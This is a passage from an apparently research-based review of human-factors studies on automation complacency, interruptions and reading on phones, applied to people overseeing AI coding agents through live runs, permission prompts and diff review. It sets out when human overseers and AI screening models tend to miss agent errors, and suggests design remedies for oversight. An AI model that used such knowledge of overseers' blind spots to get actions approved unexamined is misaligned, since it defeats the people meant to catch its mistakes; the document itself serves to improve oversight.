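The program in the 1993 experiment failed many times in each session. People rarely keep using automation that unreliable, so the result might not apply to automation that almost always works. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a program that failed once in a 30-minute session. People were less likely to notice the failure if they also had to do the manual tasks, and less likely to notice it late in the session than early on. Each person either noticed the one failure or didn't, so the experiment can't measure any individual's ability precisely. It does suggest that someone who would catch an agent's mistake in the first ten minutes may miss the same mistake in the last ten.

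Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also had people fly by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. People who trusted the system more monitored it less well.

Incident reports from real cockpits support the laboratory findings. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common way crews lost track of what was going on, and distraction by another task was the most common reason for it. In one of Gawron's examples, the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in 1972, the crew were busy with a landing-gear light while the aircraft slowly descended. Incident reports can't show how often crews were just as distracted and nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to work out how large the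 risk is.

### Several displays with different reliability

Someone overseeing three agents has to divide her attention among the agents and her own work. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and recorded where they looked. People detected fewer automation failures under high workload than under low workload.

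Participants also gave the three displays roughly equal attention throughout the experiment, and they detected failures at about the same rate regardless of a display's reliability. If each display handles the same number of events, the least reliable one makes 60% of all the errors and the most reliable one makes 10%. Yet people behaved as if they had one level of trust for the whole system. Someone supervising a dependable agent and an erratic one may likewise check both equally often, unless the screen shows which one is less reliable.

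People also missed the automation's failures about 2.5 times as often when it overlooked a real problem as when it raised a false alarm, presumably because an alarm gave them something to examine. The same difference probably applies to the AI models that screen agents' actions, since a wrongly blocked command may lead to a question, unlike a wrongly approved one.

Eye tracking helps explain these misses. Merritt and colleagues describe studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked at the automated process less than operators who caught them. Signal detection theory assumes that a person examines an item before judging it. Someone who never looks at a gauge has made no judgement, so her miss reflects neither low sensitivity nor a high criterion.

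### When it makes sense not to look

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call this behaviour complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them constantly, so the sensible policy is to look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Someone who follows that policy perfectly will still miss some failures while she is looking elsewhere. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

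Suppose an overseer takes ten seconds to check an agent's latest step, and an error she misses takes her ten minutes to repair later. If one step in 20 is wrong, each check saves her 30 seconds of repair on average, so she should check every step. If one step in 100 is wrong, a check saves only six seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes. She would then do better never to check, and missing every error would not mean she had chosen badly. But if an error takes ten hours to repair, each check saves six minutes on average, even when only one step in 100 is wrong. How often she should check depends on how serious the errors are as much as on how often the agent makes them.

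Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did the calculation needed to address the objection. They modelled the best way to divide looks among the tasks in a flight simulation, one of which was automated, and assigned a penalty for departing from it. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment.

In this model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did not justify looking less. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were complacent, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency doesn't explain this improvement, and it is hard to see how growing complacency could produce it. The conclusion depends on the costs assumed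 in the model, however, and participants may not have shared those assumptions.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and accepted part of the objection. As Merritt and colleagues summarise their view, complacency requires a person monitoring automation, checks that fall below some standard, and a failure in performance as a result, so a miss alone does not establish it. Parasuraman and Manzey also accept that favouring manual tasks may be rational when automation is very reliable. But they maintain that complacency is a real effect of having several tasks at once, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Even a sensible shift of attention can delay or prevent the discovery of an error.

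I find this reply is mostly convincing about what happens and less so about whose fault it is.

 

The best remedy depends on whether the overseer's policy for checking was rational, even though an error such as a deleted branch does the same harm either way. If people check less often than they think they should, a reminder might help. If they already check about as often as the stakes seem to justify, they will soon ignore the reminder, and it would be better to make checking quicker or errors easier to undo.

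The share of malfunctions caught also depends on the automation, not just the person. If a program catches 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%, as in the 1997 experiment) and a person catches 32% of the rest, together they catch about 92%, compared with 75% for a person working by hand. If the program catches only 9 of 16, together they catch about 70%, which is worse than the person alone. Reliable automation can therefore improve the overall result even when it makes monitoring worse. The same may be true when people let an AI model screen their agent's commands, provided that the model is good and the errors it overlooks are no worse than the ones it catches.

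### Learning how reliable the automation is

An overseer has to know how reliable an agent is to judge how often to check it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated adviser. After every ship, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. In most versions of the task, the adviser's reliability changed partway through without warning. In one version, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

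The estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The adviser's most recent performance had a particularly large effect. One of the simplest models that Strickland and colleagues consider, the delta rule, produces this pattern:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, an overseer who thinks an agent is 90% reliable would lower her estimate to 81% after one error. Three correct results would bring it back up to 86%. Something that happened 30 results ago would count for about a twenty-fifth as much as the latest one.

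Recent failures could partly explain why people kept watching the variable program in the 1993 study, since each unreliable period would have renewed their doubts. But they can't be the whole explanation, because people with a constantly unreliable program also saw plenty of recent failures and still monitored it poorly.

Lower trust may not change what people do, either. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to a computer. About 35% used the computer under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, and the proportion didn't drop after it failed. In a follow-up, a third of the pilots kept using the computer the whole time it was failing.

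The students in the ship experiments always learned whether the adviser had been right, and Strickland and colleagues don't describe any test of whether being busy changes how people learn. An overseer gets no feedback about a silent defect, so she will probably count it as a success. If an agent is right 90% of the time and she notices half of its errors, it will seem right 95% of the time. If distraction means she notices only a fifth of them, it will seem right 98% of the time, so she will seem to have less reason to check.

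### Whether some people are more prone to it

Since the early 1990s, researchers have used questionnaires to look for people who are more likely than others to become complacent. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students did the steering, fuel and monitoring tasks in two 40-minute sessions. Students who scored high for "complacency potential" monitored the automation worse than those who scored low.

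But they also steered worse. If they had been neglecting the automation in favour of their manual tasks, they would probably have steered better, or at least no worse. Their complacency scores correlated closely with their scores for everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71) and with how easily they got bored (0.60). People who scored high on the questionnaire may have been those who find it hard to concentrate on anything.

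Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions about monitoring automation under a heavy workload and tried them on 475 people online. Answers to the questions about monitoring had a moderate correlation (−0.42) with complacency in imaginary situations, while answers to the questions about using automation to ease one's workload did not predict it. Both measures were self-reported and the study didn't observe anyone monitoring automation, so it would be premature to choose overseers based on these questions.

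### Handing the task back

If people stop watching a task because a computer has taken it over, giving the task back for a while might restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the same flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). People flew three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes before the program resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take over. A control group left the program running throughout.

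All the groups monitored poorly for the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups in which people took the gauges back caught significantly more of the program's failures than the control group. In an earlier report of this work in Morrison's collection, with 18 people, detection averaged about 35% before the ten minutes and about 62% after them. Pilots also improved.

When only the worst monitors take over, some of them would have improved anyway, because their poor performance was partly bad luck. The group in which everyone took over doesn't have this problem, and it improved by about the same amount. The comparison doesn't show why the ten minutes helped. People may have relearned how often malfunctions happen, or any change of routine might have helped.

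The benefit faded with time, but when people took the gauges back a second time, in the next session, their detection stayed above its original level. Frequently handing tasks back and forth may cause problems, though. In another experiment in the collection, people could automate the steering for two minutes at a time, and did so between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. Preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches, although people who were already struggling may have used the automation more often.

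A person who takes over a task also loses the program's help. If 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes and the program catches 14, a person who catches 35% of the other two leaves 1.3 undetected. When she does the task by hand for ten minutes and catches 75% of all 16, she misses four. If she then catches 62% of the malfunctions the program misses, about 0.8 go undetected every ten minutes. The ten minutes by hand let through 2.7 extra malfunctions, and each later ten-minute period saves only about half of one, so it would take 50 minutes to make up for them. The experiment continued for only 40 minutes after the manual period, and the benefit fades over time.

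An overseer of AI agents could avoid this drawback by leaving the automatic screening on while she judged every command herself for ten minutes. The screening could still block anything dangerous that she allowed, and comparing her answers with the model's would give her some of the feedback that the students had in the ship experiments. Nobody in these studies tried this, but it would keep the part of the remedy that seemed to work.

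### From engine gauges to a running agent

Of the four review tasks, watching a live run is the most like watching engine gauges. Both continue whether or not the person is looking, and neither requires a response. A person with something else to do can reasonably assume that the system is working properly. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position. For this kind of supervision, the experiments give good reason to expect that a second task will make people miss failures, even ones that are easy to see.

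The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over to supervising AI agents. The program in the 1997 experiment overlooked at least one malfunction in eight, and people knew they were there to catch failures. The gauges were also on the same screen as their other tasks, so they could check them just by moving their eyes. A developer has to pick up her phone, open the app and work out what the agent is doing, perhaps after an hour away rather than a few seconds.

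These experiments measured failures to look at the automation. A permission prompt largely prevents such failures, but the supervisor still has to judge the command well. Foroughi and colleagues' finding about needless alarms and overlooked problems is more relevant to commands that never trigger a prompt.

Judging a plan or finished code is even less like watching gauges. In Morrison's collection, Morrison, Cohen and Gluckman distinguish tasks in which people mainly have to detect an event, after which the right response is obvious, from tasks that require diagnosis and strategy. Monitoring gauges is a detection task, but finding a rounding error in an invoicing routine requires diagnosis, and a reviewer can miss the error even when she gives the code her full attention. Someone who caught nearly every engine malfunction when she had nothing else to do could not expect to catch nearly every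 silent defect under the same conditions.

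## Laboratory studies of interruption and return

In the gauge experiments, people could switch their attention between tasks whenever they liked, but notifications arrive at moments the recipient doesn't choose. If an agent's prompt appears during a meeting, the developer may misjudge the command because she is still thinking about the meeting. If a colleague walks up while she is reading a diff, she may return to the wrong place in it. Psychologists have mostly studied how interruptions affect the interrupted task, but for permission prompts, how well people handle the interruption itself matters just as much.

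### A permission request in the middle of a memory task

Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which browser extension permissions were harmful and which were acceptable. Each person had to sort the whole list correctly before starting the experiment. They then saw requests like those in Google's Chrome browser, and had to reject any that included a harmful permission and accept the rest.

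Each person lay in a brain scanner and answered 54 requests, 18 in each of three conditions. In the busy condition, they spent five seconds memorising a seven-digit code, answered a request that stayed on the screen for about seven seconds, and then picked the code out of a list. In another condition, they picked out the code before the request appeared. In the third, they had no code to remember.

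| When the request appeared | Wrong responses |
|---|---|
| While people were holding the code in mind | 22.9% |
| After they had picked out the code | 8.8% |
| With no code to remember | 7.4% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Moving the request by a few seconds therefore removed nearly all the harm.

These percentages correspond to 99, 38 and 32 of the 432 requests in each condition, so they seem to combine harmful requests that people accepted with harmless ones that they rejected. This makes it hard to tell whether busy people became worse at distinguishing the two or just more willing to accept requests. Suppose half the requests were harmful. If people made both mistakes equally often, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.9 to 1.5 when they were busy. But the same totals could arise with no loss of sensitivity if busy people accepted 46% of the harmful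 requests and rejected almost none of the harmless ones.

The brain scans slightly favour a loss of sensitivity. A region that people use to recall facts was less active when the request interrupted the memory task, and people with larger drops in activity tended to have larger rises in errors. That would make sense if participants had trouble recalling which permissions were harmful. But the drop in activity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in errors, and 24 people is a small sample for a correlation.

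Like the experiment's participants, the developer has to compare a request with something she remembers while keeping something else in mind. But her prompt doesn't disappear after seven seconds, so she can finish her sentence before reading it. She also hasn't just passed a quiz on what the agent may do. The experiment supports waiting a few seconds for a quiet moment, but not necessarily waiting an hour, by which time she may have forgotten what she asked for.

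Williams found a similar effect with deceptive messages. People were more likely to accept fraudulent computer updates when the messages interrupted a demanding memory task than when they judged such messages afterwards. But the later judgements were part of a questionnaire, and people may be more suspicious of a message when a researcher asks them about it.

### Nine moments to show the same message

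Jenkins and colleagues then tried a more realistic version with 856 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants thought they were helping to build a video archive. They watched a 30-second advertisement, summarised it in at least 25 words, waited ten seconds while a website appeared to process the summary, and copied a confirmation code to another page to get paid. At some point, each person saw one message from Chrome offering to remove unwanted software. Google engineers who worked on the real message helped to choose the quiet moments for showing it.

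| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the website to process the video | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| On opening the first page | 45% |
| On moving to the second website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

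Jenkins and colleagues found that people ignored the message less at every quiet moment tested than at any busy one, even after controlling for how long it had been on the screen. People also ignored it less when they were waiting for something and had nothing to do than when they had just finished one task and were about to start another.

The online experiment counted a message as ignored if the participant pressed neither of its buttons. Clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message on purpose, thinking it was malware. The online experiment therefore measured whether people responded to the message at all, while the scanner experiment measured whether they gave the right answer.

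Ignoring an agent that has stopped to ask permission wastes time but doesn't approve anything, whereas ignoring a notice about something odd from an agent that has carried on working may let an error through. The participants had little reason to care about the message, since they were earning a dollar for about six minutes' work and it had nothing to do with their pay. An overseer who needs the agent's work would probably ignore fewer messages than they did.

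People who did respond at busy moments moved the mouse faster and in a straighter line than those who responded at quiet ones. Jenkins and colleagues take this as a sign that the people responding at busy moments were thinking less about the message. This evidence is indirect, but it is the online experiment's closest parallel to the behavior of the developer who taps Allow to get back to her conversation.

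An agent's developer could try to time its prompts better. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes two trials from 2025 that changed when or how AI coding assistants offered help. In one, with 65 participants, 90% preferred an assistant that adapted to what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. In the other, which lasted two months, delaying code suggestions in response to feedback raised the acceptance rate from 4.9% to 18.6%. Better timing made the suggestions more welcome, but acceptance rates, like approval rates, don't show how well people judged the suggestions.

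A good moment to interrupt may also be harder to find on a phone. A browser can detect that a page is loading, but an agent's app would have to guess from a calendar or the phone's movements whether the user is free. Some requests also can't wait, such as when an agent needs permission to stop a process that is filling up a disk.

### Losing one's place

Conversely, other work can interrupt a review. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied how easily interruptions of only a few seconds make people lose their place.

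In one study, 300 students did a task with seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, they looked at a letter and a digit on the screen and made a simple choice. For the U step, they decided whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, for N whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and for R whether a character was red or yellow. After L they went back to U. Every six steps on average, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters into it before continuing.

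| Characters to type | Average interruption | Steps out of order, normally | Steps out of order, just after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.8 seconds | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Four | 4.4 seconds | 1.8% | 5.8% |

After an interruption, the students were as good as before at the choices themselves, such as telling red from yellow, but they were more likely to be doing the wrong step. Their first step took only 0.3 seconds more than usual after the longer interruption, and no extra time after the shorter one. A person who has lost their place may therefore feel, and look, as if they have resumed smoothly.

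The shorter interruption took about as long as one ordinary step, so the passage of time alone can't explain why the students lost their place. Altmann and colleagues suggest that thinking about one step prepares a person for the next, and that an interruption cuts off this preparation.

When they weren't interrupted, students were more likely to skip a step than to repeat the one they had just done. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat it. This is somewhat reassuring for reviewers, because checking a file twice wastes a minute, while skipping it leaves any error in it unfound. But the interruptions made both mistakes more common.

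Suppose a reviewer is interrupted ten times while working through a long checklist, and each time has a 5.8% chance of resuming in the wrong place. The chance that she does so at least once is 45%. Over ten steps at the normal rate of 1.8%, it would be 17%.

A reviewer reading a real diff has more help keeping her place than the students had. The file is still open where she left it, and she can tick off each file as she finishes. The students could see the rules for each step on a sheet of paper, but nothing showed which step they had reached. The result is therefore most relevant to checks where the screen doesn't show progress, such as going through every part of a program that uses a changed function and confirming that each part still works. It is less relevant to a single permission prompt, which has few steps to lose track of.

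Experience may help less than one would hope. In a later experiment by Altmann and Hambrick, reported by PsyPost, 224 people did a similar task on two days. Altmann warned that people who have become faster with practice may remember their place less accurately after an interruption, unless they have also found a way to keep track of it. An overseer who has learned to review diffs quickly may have the same weakness.

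### How long it takes to resume

The resumption lag is the time between returning to a task and taking the first useful action on it. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) measured this lag in students programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse until the recorder came back.

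In the first experiment, with 12 students, the first click after an interruption took 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. The second experiment used interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. The average lags closely fitted a logarithmic curve,

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds),

which gives about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the increase came in the first 15 to 25 seconds. Students also took a wrong step more often after long interruptions, in about 10% of cases after 38 or 58 seconds compared with 2% after three.

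Harder interruptions also led to longer lags. In a third experiment, 36 students either looked at a blank screen, followed the aeroplane, or listened to letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Their average lags were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 seconds, respectively. With the letter task, the lag also grew more steeply as the interruption got longer, and students made wrong steps 6% of the time, compared with 1–2% in the other groups. Monk and colleagues conclude that people use any spare attention during an interruption to rehearse what they were doing. A developer who leaves a review to refill her coffee should therefore return to it more easily than one who leaves to answer a hard question.

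The evidence on similarity between the interruption and the main task is less consistent. Monk and colleagues cite several studies in which similarity mattered. But in the UNRAVEL experiment, students who during interruptions typed letters that were also answers in the main task made no more errors than those who typed digits. Reviewing two agents' work on similar code might be more confusing than alternating between code and email, but these results don't establish that.

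All these lags are tiny compared with what programmers experience. If the logarithmic curve held for an hour, which nobody has shown, it would predict a lag of only 2.6 seconds. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers at work. The programmers resumed programming within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of sessions, and started editing without first looking at other places in the code in only 7%. Reviewing a diff is much more like the programmers' task of rebuilding their understanding of a program than the students' task of remembering which button came next, so the laboratory lags are better for comparing interruptions than for estimating how many minutes an overseer will lose.

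### Interrupted code reading

In a 2024 experiment, *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach studied interruptions during tasks closer to software review. They asked 20 computer science students to write a small game, answer questions about short programs, and review changes to a larger one. Meanwhile, messages popped up on the screen, and a student or professor sometimes walked in to ask a question. The participants didn't know that the interruptions were part of the experiment.

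Participants took longer to read code when they were interrupted by a message that seemed to come from the professor in charge. The effect was clearest on the easiest of the three problems, which took 230 seconds longer, or more than twice as long. The differences on the two harder problems were 90 and 24 seconds, and both could easily be due to chance.

*A paper to forget about* (2024), a post on the software research blog Shape of Code, harshly criticizes these results. It argues that a three-minute task will obviously take longer if a message pops up in the middle, and that the statistics for the harder problems make comparing them meaningless. Both criticisms seem right. Ma and colleagues subtracted the time people spent talking to a visitor, but they don't mention subtracting time spent on the pop-up messages.

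Their results for code review are even stranger. Among participants who saw an advertisement, those who also had a visitor finished the task about 30 minutes sooner than those who didn't. There is no obvious reason a visitor would speed up the work, and with 20 people spread across several combinations of interruptions, a few unusually slow participants could produce such a gap.

The review task was well suited to studying silent defects, because participants had to accept or reject seven small changes, of which two fixed errors and five introduced new ones. But the performance results cover how long people took and how productive they felt, not how many of the five bad changes they accepted. An experiment that counted those would provide much more evidence about interrupted oversight.

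Overseers also interrupt themselves. In *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues (2018) studied 4,910 recorded tasks of 17 developers and found that voluntary task switches could be more disruptive than external interruptions. The developers were at work rather than in a laboratory, and they may have been more likely to abandon a task that was already going badly. Still, turning off notifications won't solve the problem for an overseer who keeps leaving a review to check on her other agents.

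### When interruptions do no harm

Several experiments found that interruptions did not worsen performance. Monk and colleagues describe a well-known 1989 study in which people moved through a computer game collecting objects from a memorised list. Interrupting them with arithmetic for 30 seconds, or for nearly three minutes, did not make them play worse. Monk and colleagues argue that the study compared overall performance before and after the interruption, which would hide a brief delay on returning to the game. But the result also suggests that any such delay was too small to make much difference to how people played.

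Interruptions can speed people up. In Monk's first experiment, students clicked about every half second once they resumed, nearly twice as fast as in the sessions without interruptions. Monk and colleagues also review studies in which office workers finished editing tasks faster when interrupted, and in which interruptions improved decisions in simple tasks but worsened them in complex ones. People may become more alert, or hurry to make up for lost time. Altmann and colleagues add that a short break can restore attention during a long, monotonous task.

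Checking a list of file names is simple in this sense, but deciding whether a change to a payment system is safe isn't simple. An interruption might therefore do little harm to a routine approval, or even help someone who has been reading a trace for an hour. In a difficult review, hurrying after an interruption is a risk.

*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* also found that interrupting people while they gathered information for a choice had no overall effect on how good their choice was. People didn't change how they looked for information, and they seem to have remembered some of what they had learned before the interruption and combined it with what they read afterwards.

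That is a sensible way to resume if nothing has changed, but an agent may keep working during the interruption. Suppose the developer sees that all the tests have passed, takes a phone call, and returns to read the rest of the diff. If the agent has changed another file in the meantime, her memory of the tests is accurate but out of date, and she would rely on it without feeling that she had forgotten anything. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) mentions aviation research that found interruptions can damage people's awareness of a changing situation. An agent could avoid the problem by freezing the version under review, or by marking whatever has changed since the overseer last looked.

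### Remembering to do something later

An interruption can also make people forget something they meant to do, though the laboratory evidence for this is weaker than everyday experience suggests. In experiments that Monk and colleagues review, people could remember an intention for 5 to 40 seconds while doing something else, and a 20-second interruption was no worse than a 10-second one. In another experiment, people forgot the final step of a task somewhat more often after a 45-second interruption than after a 15-second one, but the difference wasn't reliable.

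These delays are far too short to reassure an overseer who plans to withdraw an agent's extra access after lunch. In one of the experiments, asking people to plan exactly when and how they would carry out their intention worked no better than telling them to rehearse it. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes, rather than memory, to resume their work.

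### A few seconds' warning

Altmann and Trafton thought that people use the moments before an interruption to prepare for returning to their task. To test this, they had 96 students plan attacks by simulated tanks, dividing limited fuel and ammunition among the tanks. Thirty times in an hour, the computer switched the students to a radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. Their first action after returning took 3.8 seconds, twice the usual 1.9.

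Before each switch, an alert gave them two, four, six or eight seconds' warning, during which they couldn't do anything more with the tanks. Half of them could still see the planning screen during the warning, and the other half saw a blank screen. With two or four seconds' warning, seeing the planning screen made no difference. With eight seconds, those who could see it resumed faster, and with six seconds the result was borderline. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people take several seconds to link their plan to cues on the screen.

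The evidence for longer warnings is not strong, however. Students who could see the plan didn't resume any faster with eight seconds' warning than with two. The gap appeared because students with a blank screen seemed to get slower with the longer warning, perhaps as their minds wandered. The safer conclusion is that people should be able to see their work during any warning they get. A phone notification that covers the diff, or an app that jumps straight to another agent's prompt, would hide what they could use as a reminder.

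Hodgetts and Jones instead told people in advance how long the interruption would be. According to Monk and colleagues, this didn't help people resume their task. Having a few seconds to note one's place before an interruption is apparently more useful than knowing how long it will last.

Choosing where to stop also helps. *Programmer Interrupted*, an overview of research on programmers, reports that interruptions do less damage if people can first save their mental state or reach a good stopping point. Programmers especially dislike being interrupted while editing in several places, searching through code, or tracing how data and control pass through a program. Reading a diff involves a lot of this tracing. Before turning to a colleague who can wait, an overseer should therefore finish tracing the function she is reading and write down what she still has to check.

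## Studies of reading and judging on a phone

A developer who waits until her meeting ends to open an agent's prompt avoids the interruption, but she may still read the prompt on a phone. No published study appears to have compared how well people approve AI agents' actions on a phone and on a computer. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people read texts, chose hotels, judged messages or approved logins. Phone users are often on a train or in a queue, so the most useful experiments change only the device, not the task or the surroundings.

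### Understanding a text

In *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues pooled experiments that compared paper with tablets and e-readers. In the 38 comparisons where different people read on paper and on a handheld device, the device readers scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on average. In the 21 where the same people used both, the gap was 0.10. These effects are small. With a gap of 0.11, the average handheld reader would do better than roughly 45% of paper readers, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

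Salmerón and colleagues left out phones, and they compared screens with paper, which few overseers would otherwise use to read a diff. They describe two earlier meta-analyses that checked whether computers and handheld devices do worse than paper by different amounts. Neither found a difference, but one included only 12 studies of handheld devices and the other only two.

Experiments with phone-sized screens have had mixed results. Sanchez and Goolsbee (2010) found that students remembered fewer facts from 500-word texts on a phone-sized screen than on a desktop computer, and fewer still when larger type made them scroll more. Moran (2016) tested 276 people and found slightly better understanding on phones, but the advantage shrank for longer, harder texts.

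In Norway, 145 students read a 1,500-word text on a phone or a tablet, then wrote a comparison that required combining facts from different paragraphs. They averaged 8.1 points out of 22 on the phone and 8.8 on the tablet, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Whether they scrolled or turned pages may have mattered more. Students who scrolled averaged 7.9 and those who turned pages averaged 9.1, a difference that was close to statistically significant. Those who scrolled also went back to reread less often, an average of 2.5 times compared with 3.5. If the same is true of diffs, an app that lets people page through a diff one file at a time might help more than a slightly larger phone.

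People may also pay less attention to a small picture. *Screen size matters* (2019) reports an experiment in which Dunaway and colleagues showed people seven news stories on a computer monitor, with the video either 13 or 5 inches wide. Measurements of heart rate and skin conductance showed that people paid less attention to the small video and reacted to it less. Since everyone used a monitor, phone habits can't explain the difference. But noticing an odd step in an agent's trace is very different from reacting physically to a news story about a fire.

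### Comparing things that don't fit on one page

Reading on a phone usually means a smaller screen and content that the website or app has rearranged to fit, often by moving details to other pages. Papismedov and Fink (2019) separated these two changes in *Do Consumers Make Less Accurate Decisions When They Use Mobiles?*

In their first experiment, 130 engineering students in a university laboratory each chose a hotel room twice, from 11 hotels each time. About half used their own phones, and the rest used PCs with large monitors. For one choice, the main page listed eight facts about every hotel, including its price, its cleanliness score and whether breakfast was free. For the other, it listed only three, and students had to open a hotel's own page to see the rest. Both phone and PC users therefore saw the full list and the short one.

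The students had already said how much each fact mattered to them and what they would prefer. Papismedov and Fink used these answers to rank the hotels for each student, then counted how many higher-ranked hotels the student had passed over. Someone choosing at random would pass over five on average. A second experiment, with 174 students, was the same except that the short list showed either the three facts the student cared about most or the three they cared about least.

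| Device | Facts on the main page | Better hotels passed over, first experiment | Better hotels passed over, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | All eight | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| Phone | All eight | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| PC | Three | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| Phone | Three | 2.59 | 3.36 |

The short list led to worse choices in both experiments, whether people used a phone or a PC. The device made almost no difference when all the facts were on one page. With the short list, phone users did somewhat worse than PC users in the second experiment, but the evidence that the device mattered was weak.

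Students also reported that the short list gave them less information to deal with, even though they made worse choices with it. On a phone, an overseer could likewise find an agent's prompt easier to answer but answer it worse, because the app has moved the difficult details elsewhere.

Showing the right details helped somewhat. When the short list contained the facts a student cared about most, students opened about 1.2 more hotel pages than with the full list, compared with 3.5 more when it contained the facts they cared about least. Their choices also seemed to suffer less, but that difference wasn't reliable. Fink and Papismedov (2022), in *On the same page?*, suggest encouraging phone users to switch to the desktop version of a site when the quality of a decision matters a lot. A permission prompt could similarly show the whole command on one page, even if the type is small. This wouldn't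 work for a 2,000-line diff, which is too long to fit on one page.

*Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* gives further reason to doubt that phones in themselves make people careless. In three experiments, 823 people answered trick questions, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. The questions had the same narrow layout on phones and computers. Phone and computer users differed when they picked their own device, but the researchers found no general difference when they assigned devices at random or had each person use both. People also pick their own device when they approve an agent's actions, so a difference between phone and desktop approvals in its logs may not be caused by the phone. Phone approvals may come from different people, who may also save hard prompts for their desks.

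The surroundings may matter more than the device. In a large survey that included short online tests of attention and reaction, people with keyboards and people with touch screens scored similarly. About one person in eight reported an interruption, and those people did worse.

Phones seem to discourage people from looking things up. *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* also reviews 79 earlier studies, in which phone users tended to search for less additional information, click through fewer pages and switch windows less often. They also did worse when researchers asked them to find answers online. Investors judged company disclosures less well on a phone than on a PC, and less well than on a phone version that needed less scrolling. *An Investigation of Using a Tablet Computer for Searching on the Web* (Debue, Oufi and van de Leemput, 2020) found a similar disadvantage for tablets. In this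 laboratory study, 69 people searched Wikipedia for assigned information, and those using laptops did better than those using tablets.

Ilany Tzur and Fink, in *Mobile State of Mind*, found that phone users made less accurate decisions than PC users on mentally demanding tasks, but found no significant difference on easier ones. They tested people under natural conditions, so the phone users' surroundings may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that answering a short, self-contained prompt on a phone is safer than reviewing a long plan on one.

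### Phishing links and false news

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. If phones made people less careful in general, phone users should fall for more of them, and early evidence suggested that they did. Virus Bulletin's *Mobile users more vulnerable to phishing* (2011) describes records from web servers that hosted fake login pages, where mobile users were three times as likely as others to submit their details. But these records cover only people who had already opened the fake page, so they don't show how many phone users ignored the message.

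More recent studies found that people click fewer suspicious links on phones. *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks* (Ilany-Tzur and Fink) analysed about 500,000 web requests from phones and PCs in 30 home networks during one week in 2020. The odds that a request went to a safe address rather than an unsafe one were four times as high for phones as for PCs.

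People use phones and PCs for different things, so Ilany-Tzur and Fink also ran two experiments that assigned the device at random. In each, about 250 online workers labelled pictures until a message popped up with a link unrelated to the job. If the link looked fairly safe, the odds of not clicking it were 2.7 times as high on a phone as on a PC in the first experiment, and 4.4 times as high in the second. If the link looked risky, the device made no reliable difference in either experiment.

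Phone users seem to have needed less reason to avoid a link, but the experiments give no evidence that they were better at telling risky links from safe ones. The extra links they avoided were mostly ones that looked safe, and in the first experiment neither group was reliably more likely to avoid a risky-looking link than a safe-looking one.

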